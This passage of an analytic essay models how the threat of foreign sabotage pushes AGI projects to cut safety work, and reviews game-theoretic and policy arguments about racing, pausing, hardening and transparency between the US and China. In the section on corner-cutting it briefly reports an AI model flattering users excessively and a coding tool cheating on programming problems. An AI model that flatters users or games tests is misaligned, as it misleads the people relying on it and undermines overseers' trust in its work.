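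Raising the harm from an attack, L, has the opposite effect. It makes the project more willing to risk an accident, because the attack it is trying to escape is worse. It also makes stopping more attractive. A rival that threatens severe harm may therefore lead a cautious government to stop and a determined one to race recklessly, and the rival may not know in advance which kind of government it faces.

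### The price of a pause

In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Suppose a project facing an attack hazard of 0.05 a month did the same. Two weeks is about half a month, so the pause would multiply the project's chance of surviving by e^(−0.025), or 0.975, a reduction of about 2.5 percent. For the middle project in the table, the chance of finishing before an attack would drop from 53.2 to 51.8 percent.

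If the project did nothing useful in those two weeks, the loss would be about 0.015V. If it spent them on safety work, its accident risk would drop from 23.1 to 21.2 percent, which would almost offset the loss from the delay and leave the government worse off by less than a thousandth of V. The two effects nearly cancel because the project had already chosen its best schedule, at which the gain from a little more safety work about equals the loss from the added delay. A project that had planned only one month of safety work would gain about 0.018V from the pause.

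A six-month pause at a hazard of 0.05 per month would reduce the project's chance of surviving by 26 percent, while a two-week pause at 0.10 per month would reduce it by about 5 percent. The threat of attack is therefore a poor reason to refuse a short pause to fix a known fault, but a reasonable one to refuse an open-ended pause. The calculation leaves out whatever a competitor gains during the pause.

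### The choice to accelerate

Governments may simply decide whether to hurry, without calculating a schedule in this way. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models that decision for two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which accounts for misuse, loss of control or war.

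The outcome then depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so the left side is 16. If both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 76 − c. When c is 10, that is 66, so each country is better off accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 25, accelerating alone brings only 51, so if both countries are at the baseline, neither gains by being the first to accelerate. But if both are already accelerating, neither will slow down alone, because its expected payoff would fall from 35 to 19. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and conclude that countries need ways to check on each other before they can settle on the better outcome.

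Their model has no saboteur either. A threat present in every month of work would affect the slower country most, because it is exposed for longer, and so would lower x. If x fell from 0.3 to 0.2 in the example, the dividing line would rise from 16 to 24. Two countries that could have trusted each other to go slowly at a shared cost of 20 would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. A threat aimed only at the country that accelerates would raise x and have the opposite effect.

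These results depend heavily on the assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under this assumption, a country whose rival is already accelerating adds no danger by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues list this among their model's limits. In the example, if the second country's acceleration raised its own expected cost by more than 16, it would do better to stay at the baseline even against an accelerating rival.

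Others object to calling the race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs that usually justify racing, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that these beliefs make the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If leaders consider losing control nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side gains by building while the other pauses once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent. If they consider losing control only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. In this calculation, neither threshold depends on how bad losing the race would be.

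These arguments and those of Abraham and colleagues are closer than their titles suggest. Both find a prisoner's dilemma when leaders think the shared danger is small and a question of trust when they think it is large. They disagree about what leaders believe. The forum post cites the heads of several AI companies who have called loss of control a real possibility, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance at 10 percent or more. But these executives would not decide whether to sabotage a foreign project, and saying that a risk exists does not show how much of it someone would accept to avoid defeat.

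*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, includes sabotage as a move in the game. In the simplest version, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse in each case. The growing danger from misuse, proliferation and AI systems that do not do what their makers intend could restore cooperation. In the safety-time model, a threat of sabotage increases this danger. If both governments noticed the connection, the threat might push them towards an agreement, but a government that noticed only the threat would hurry.

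### Risks that governments and companies have taken

States have accepted accident risks for the sake of speed before. Stafford and colleagues recall the physicists who met in secret at Berkeley in 1942 to discuss the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945, and the physicists carried it out anyway. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the American program, but it cannot explain why the test went ahead, because Germany had surrendered in May.

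President Eisenhower's choice is closer to that of a threatened project. He allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons without his approval if the Soviet Union invaded, in case an attack cut their communications. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war nobody wanted. Stafford and colleagues note that he kept the decision secret, so it did nothing to deter the Soviets. He accepted a greater chance of an accident to avoid being unable to respond to an attack.

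On 27 October 1966, China launched a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead over its own territory. The missile flew roughly 900 kilometres from a base in the northwest to the test site at Lop Nur, where the warhead exploded as planned. A failure in flight could have dropped the warhead on China, and an earlier missile of the same family had crashed soon after launch in 1962. It is unclear how likely Chinese leaders thought another crash was.

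China's motive is uncertain too. Its 1964 test had shown that it could build a bomb but not that it could deliver one, and by 1966 American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam and relations with Moscow were poor. A government that feared attack would want to demonstrate a complete weapon quickly. But China was also hurrying for prestige, and other nuclear powers had taken a similar risk. The Soviet Union flew a live warhead over its own land in 1956, and the United States fired one from a submarine over the Pacific in 1962. Neither was hurrying to finish its first bomb, so the Chinese flight is weak evidence that a threat makes a state accept more danger. Israel's hasty assembly of its first devices before the 1967 war is a better example, though little is known about how safe those devices were.

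The policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI companies already cut corners even without a threat of attack. He noted that the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let each company relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Outside testers had a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held finished models back for many months.

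Companies may have become faster at testing, which would be harmless, but Brundage thinks this explains only part of the change, because otherwise they would be catching more faults before release. He notes that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and that people reported Anthropic's coding tool sometimes cheating on programming problems. These faults are minor compared with a loss of control, and a company might take more care when more is at stake. But they appeared in a market where the penalty for being late is lost sales. In the model's terms, the companies already faced a hazard without any threat of sabotage.

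### Where the model could mislead

The model holds the hazard constant, but a rival is likely to become more alarmed as a project nears its end. The accident risk a project accepts depends on the hazard during the safety work, not the hazard before it. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 for the 8 months of other work, then doubles to 0.10 while the project tests a nearly finished system. The project accepts a 37.5 percent accident risk, the same risk it would accept if it carried on under a constant hazard of 0.10. A constant hazard of 0.10 would have stopped the project, but here carrying on is worth 0.03V from the start, because the project faces the lower hazard for most of the wait. A threat that grows late is therefore worse for safety than one that is high from the beginning.

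If the hazard instead fell to 0.02 during testing, the project would do 9.2 months of safety work and accept a 10.7 percent accident risk. The risk it accepts depends heavily on whether a rival can recognise safety work.

The model also assumes a single decision-maker who knows λ, r0 and k. In practice, intelligence officers estimate the hazard, engineers estimate the accident risk, and a company and a government may both have a say in the schedule. Each has reasons to bias its estimates. A company that wants fewer safety rules can exaggerate the foreign threat, and if it persuades the government that a hazard of 0.02 is 0.05, the accepted accident risk more than doubles. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that countries control the pace and that both countries see the same risks, and say that dropping either assumption could change the outcome.

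A threatened company accepts more accident risk when it also has domestic competitors. Suppose the hazard of sabotage is 0.05, the hazard of a domestic competitor finishing first is also 0.05, and the company dislikes both outcomes equally. The combined hazard is 0.10, so the company accepts a 37.5 percent accident risk. A government could decide to stop at that level of risk, but a company gains nothing by stopping if its competitor will then win. This is one reason to expect a threatened country with many projects to be less safe than one with a single project, as long as the single project is not reckless for other reasons.

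In the model, safety work only delays the project and lowers its accident risk. In practice, some of it can be done alongside other work. If half of it is, the project at a hazard of 0.05 accepts an accident risk of 13.0 percent instead of 23.1 percent and does about eight months of safety work, only four of which add to the schedule. Some safety work also protects against sabotage, since restricting access to a system's weights and closely monitoring its behavior also hinder intruders. Skimping on safety can also slow a project down. Abraham and colleagues suggest that small accidents might provoke a public backlash that stalls development, and engineers who skip tests often have to go back and fix what they missed.

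Other changes to the assumptions make the result worse. The formula assumes that enough safety work can reduce the risk to any level, but some faults may never show up in testing. If such faults account for 10 of the initial 50 percentage points of risk, a project facing a hazard of 0.05 accepts a 30.8 percent risk. It also does slightly less safety work than before, because an extra month now removes less of the risk. Nobody knows what k is for a system more capable than its testers, or whether the risk from such a system would decline steadily at all. Under most of these changes, the threat of sabotage still leads a project to accept more accident risk, because the threat makes delay more dangerous and safety work takes time. The effect could be anywhere from trivial, if nearly all safety work runs in parallel, to larger than the table's figures.

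## How the threatening state reacts to a race

The accident risk that a threatened project accepts depends on the attack hazard λ, which so far the project has mostly had to take as given. But another government decides whether to attack, and it may act sooner if it sees the project change pace.

### The closing window

A government considering sabotage of a foreign AI project has good reasons to wait. It may learn that the project is harmless or failing, or that it can steal the results. But by waiting, it risks losing the opportunity if the project finishes or its owner protects it.

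Here is an invented example. A government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a foreign project will let its owner dominate other states, an outcome it counts as a loss of 100. An attack would certainly stop the project but would do the attacker 20 units of harm, whatever the project was for. If the government waits six months, its spies will discover the truth, and it can then attack only if it needs to. But there is a chance w that by then it will be too late. Its expected loss from waiting is

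0.3 × [(1 − w) × 20 + w × 100] = 6 + 24w

When w is 0.1, the expected loss from waiting is 8.4, and the government should wait. If the project speeds up and w rises to 0.7, the expected loss is 22.8, and the government should attack at once, although it still thinks the project is probably harmless. It should switch to attacking when w reaches about 0.58. For a government that puts the chance of domination at 50 percent, the threshold is 0.25. One that puts it below 20 percent never attacks before it knows the truth, however fast the project goes.

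While the hardening is still being built, it raises w much as speed does. Once it is finished, an attack is less likely to succeed and the rival has less reason to try one. So a project that hardens itself goes through a period when it is still easy to damage and its rival knows that it soon won't be.

A state does not have to attack just because its chance to do so is running out. The United States let China test its first nuclear bomb in 1964 even though it knew the test was coming.

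### Pace against hazard

In the simple model of the race, a project's chance of finishing before an attack is e^(−λT), where λ is the monthly hazard of an attack and T is the number of months left to finish. Racing improves this chance only if the hazard rises by a smaller proportion than the pace. If a project doubles its pace and its rival becomes twice as likely to strike in any given month, the chance doesn't change. It is 0.55 with 12 months to go at a hazard of 0.05, and also with 6 months to go at a hazard of 0.10.

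The project will usually have given up some safety work to go faster. If its 12-month schedule had 8 months of other work and 4 months of safety work, and it halves both, the accident risk rises from 26 to 36 percent under the assumptions of the earlier table on safety time.

| Schedule | Hazard per month (λ) | Chance of finishing before an attack | Chance of finishing with no attack and no accident | Value of carrying on |
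|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.11V |
| 6 months | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.21V |
| 6 months | 0.075 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11V |
| 6 months | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.03V |
| 6 months | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.11V |

If the rival does not react, hurrying nearly doubles the value of the project. If the hazard doubles in response, the project is no more likely to finish, and the chance that it ends in an accident rises from 14 to 20 percent because it has given up two months of safety work. With that loss, doubling the pace is worthwhile here only if the hazard rises by less than about half. A project that sped up by adding chips and staff, without cutting safety work, would have wasted only money if the hazard doubled.

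The rival can react only after it notices the change. If it noticed halfway through the six months, and the hazard doubled only then, the chance of finishing would be 0.64 instead of 0.55. A threatened project therefore has a reason to hurry in secret. But a rival that expects this will distrust projects that look slow, which may raise the hazard even for those that are not racing.

A rival could also discourage a race by threatening to raise the hazard of sabotage at least in proportion to any increase in a project's pace. A project that believed the threat would gain nothing by hurrying. The rival would need to measure the project's pace fairly well and convince the project that it would follow through.

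### What leaders would have to believe

How strongly a government would react to a race depends on what it expects AGI to do. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) take up this question as political scientists and leave the technical forecasts to others. They develop a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to three scenarios in which the pressure to attack over AGI might lead to war. Both this study and its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

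According to a passage from the study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders think that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially so if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state to develop and adopt AGI to keep its lead. These are more or less the beliefs that make a government want to race, so a government that acts on them should worry that its rival holds them too.

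If war is unlikely, though, fear of war is a poor reason to hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that "low" means a 5 percent chance of attack over a year, or a monthly hazard of about 0.004. Halving a 12-month schedule would then raise the chance of finishing only from 95 to about 97.5 percent, even if the rival did not react. In the safety-time model, a project facing that hazard should accept an accident risk of only about 2.5 percent. This conclusion applies to war, and the hazard of covert sabotage could be much higher.

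The finding about monopolies reverses the usual picture that the state behind attacks the leader. One plausible reason is that a state without AGI has to base an attack on a forecast, while a state that already has it knows what its rival is about to gain and may have better means of stopping it. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a government that gives up the race and plans to copy the winner's results may find that the winner attacks its project. That would make second place worth less than it seemed, so a government could want to finish first for reasons unrelated to its own exposure to sabotage. Still, the United States did not attack the Soviet program during its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s, which fits the low overall estimate.

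### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make a more alarming but conditional argument. They ask what follows if superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They don't claim that it will, but they consider the case because people who want the United States to race usually assume it, and also assume that other states are rational and well informed.

An AI advantage that made a state invulnerable would have to come suddenly. If capabilities improved gradually, other states could keep up, or see the advantage coming and interfere. The advantage would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a nuclear power could protect itself by threatening to retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see a project to gain this advantage as a threat to its survival. It would also know it had to act before the project finished, because its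 threats would no longer work afterwards. The prospect of such an advantage is therefore a reason to race and also a reason for the rival to attack.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a rival would fear American nuclear retaliation just as much, but argue that it might expect to keep a limited attack from escalating, particularly if it used conventional or cyber weapons, and might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. It would only need to destroy enough of the project to remove the lead. They add that being able to attack without nuclear weapons could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response.

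They allow that a state could race without much danger of war in three cases. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The state might keep its project secret, but they think this is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might believe it can win the race itself, but then the race is close and the first state cannot count on winning.

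A threatening state that still hopes to win the race may prefer to put its effort into its own project rather than into sabotage. If a rival's lead is large enough to end that hope, the state loses one of its reasons not to sabotage the rival.

This argument works against anyone who believes both that superintelligence will make its owner supreme and that rivals will stand by while someone builds it. It is less useful for predicting what governments will do. Leaders who, like Fearon, doubt that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence have less reason to race or to attack. Even leaders who expect a decisive advantage might prefer a risk of being dominated to a likely war between nuclear powers. The low estimate by Burdette and Demelash is consistent with the trap, which applies only to governments that hold the beliefs Burdette and Demelash regard as most dangerous.

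### Striking too early or too late

A rival also has to know what the project is doing. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, describes two mistakes a badly informed state could make. It might see a threat that isn't there. For example, American analysts could notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. The state might also miss a real threat, for instance because its spies failed to learn of a powerful new model design.

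In the closing-window example, the government could wait because it expected to learn whether the project was dangerous. Suppose instead that waiting will teach it nothing. If it thinks the project has a 30 percent chance of leading to domination, its expected loss is 30 if it never attacks and 20 if it attacks, so it should attack immediately, even though the project will be harmless seven times out of ten. If it puts the chance at 15 percent, it should never attack, even though a dangerous project will succeed about one time in seven. Better spying would make both errors less likely.

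Arnold thinks a state cannot learn enough by watching obvious indicators such as computing power, chips and data centres. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much and are much harder to see. He points to DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and the work is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories and several European ones.

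He expects the United States to have more trouble spying on Chinese AI projects than China has spying on American ones. American laboratories have had poor security, and an open society is easier to spy on, while leading Chinese firms work closely with a government that has far more freedom to watch its own citizens. Chinese developers do publish many of their models, which helps the United States a little. If he is right, American threats of sabotage are more likely than Chinese ones to rest on bad information, so a Chinese project would have less reason to believe that staying slow would keep it safe.

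Spying can make matters worse, because an intelligence service that monitors a rival's progress can use the same access to steal its secrets, and the rival cannot easily tell which it is doing. A state that fears sabotage may also spread false information to make its progress look slower, and if the other side finds out, the deception will look like evidence of a race. Arnold worries most about two states that both have projects and both fear attack. Each may expect that appearing close to superintelligence will lead the other to strike, and so decide to strike first.

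Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They are right about where the problems come from. But MAIM relies on states to sabotage dangerous projects and spare the others, so it needs accurate information more than a scheme that asks states to leave each other alone.

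Oscar Delaney, in a paper for IAPS, is more hopeful that the rival would notice. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond, and that a sudden jump would be surprising when progress has been fairly steady. Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligence project would stand out clearly from civilian AI. But Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so entangled, and often so alike, that checking on one means intruding on the other. A separate government project modeled on the Manhattan Project might well stand out, but a company that switched its existing machines to automated research would not.

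### RAND's Breakwater game

Nobody has yet had to make this decision, so researchers have begun to simulate it. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about competition between the United States and China. Its premise is that either country might use armed force, cyber warfare or other means outside normal peacetime statecraft to attack parts of the other's AI ecosystem, whether to secure a lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first.

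The designers want to learn under what conditions competitors would do this, how competitors' beliefs about how and when AI will develop affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable over time. RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, and they are not estimates of how often governments would attack.

The value of racing depends on how much sooner a state attacks when its rival speeds up. A game could test this because, unlike in history, the same crisis can be run again with players who hold different beliefs. The main weakness is that players do not risk their own cities, so they may be bolder than real leaders. They may also be more alert to sabotage, because they know the game is about it.

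### Whether hardening alarms a rival or calms it

A threatened project can protect itself as well as hurry, and writers disagree sharply about how rivals would react to that protection. Hendrycks and Khoja think a racer that hardens its project while refusing to negotiate would confirm its rivals' fears. They expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to cause panic and uncontrolled escalation, and believe that projects are more stable when they stay visible and vulnerable to each other.

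Rehman and his RAND colleagues had called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase describes the bid for dominance, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect international norms to shift toward this view as officials come to understand what superintelligence would mean.

The argument assumes that the rival already believes superintelligence would bring domination and sees no innocent reason to fortify a data centre. The first assumption may come true, but the second is doubtful in 2026. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf gave every operator near a conflict an ordinary reason for concrete and air defences, and measures meant to stop thieves also keep out saboteurs. The argument is about hardening combined with a refusal to talk, though, which is stronger evidence of bad intent than hardening alone.

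They also argue that a weaker state such as Russia, with little AI industry of its own, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Good computer security takes away both hopes, which counts against hardening.

Mazarr expects hardening to have the opposite effect. Under his alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States would promise not to attack China's AI progress, gather as much intelligence about it as possible, keep up its own investment, and make its AI industry and wider society hard to cripple, partly by hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending AI facilities. He compares this with the Cold War nuclear standoff, which he thinks stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller also take the Cold War as their model for making the AI industry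 resilient.

Hardened data centres are only partly comparable to hardened missile silos. The silos steadied the nuclear balance, at least in theory, because a state did not have to fire its missiles early in a crisis for fear of losing them. A hardened data centre reassures its owner in the same way, but it also protects work that the rival may expect to destroy its own deterrent. Mazarr can set this aside only because he expects gradual progress and assumes that the rival will expect the same. He concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that stability could end if a single great threshold appeared.

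His plan has another problem if both sides adopt it. Each would be trying to see the other's facilities while hiding its own, and the better one side hid, the less the other would see. A rival that could no longer find the data centres might be less able to attack them, but it would also have less evidence that nothing alarming was happening inside them.

The closing-window example shows that much of this dispute is about the rival's beliefs. A government that puts the chance of domination below 20 percent will not attack on a guess, even if it is certain that the project will soon be beyond its reach. Hardening does no harm with such a rival, which is roughly the one Mazarr has in mind. If the rival puts the chance at 50 percent, hardening provokes an attack once the chance of losing the opportunity to attack passes one in four, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Khoja fear. A project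 that intends to harden itself would therefore do better to start before its rival takes AGI seriously, although its own government may not take AGI seriously then either.

Frelinger, discussing the resilience proposal in RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), calls these "self-induced fears". They concern a future nobody has seen, so countries may behave unpredictably and misunderstand one another. If he is right, a government could reduce the risk to its own project by talking less about winning the world.

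### A faster race in plain view

Sarah Kreps disagrees that speed is what alarms a rival. Her chapter in Kreps and colleagues starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety frighten another that cannot tell whether they are defensive. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and intentions, and they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects the ambiguous period before AGI to be dangerous in the same way, so she favours a faster and more transparent race.

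She means moderate transparency, in which governments can see published test results, the scale of computing and other signs of capability, but not the models' design or training data. She also expects AGI to help prevent wars. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid some of the misjudgements that turn crises into fighting.

In the model's terms, Kreps claims that speed lowers T and transparency lowers λ, so both improve the odds. The claim about transparency assumes that knowing more will reassure the rival. It would if no one were near a dominating capability. But if someone were, transparency would remove the doubt that had kept the rival waiting.

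She also assumes there is plenty of time, since she expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Cutting development from 20 years to 10 would still leave a rival years to adjust its forces or negotiate. Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, going faster saves months and leaves very little time to build trust.

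Kreps recognises that openness is hard to get, because a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it, and she thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy. She proposes building transparency in steps, by tracking computing power, auditing hardware openly and measuring data centres' energy use. These measures would let a state show restraint without admitting foreign inspectors. The collection's editors ask whether competition will make even this much openness less likely.
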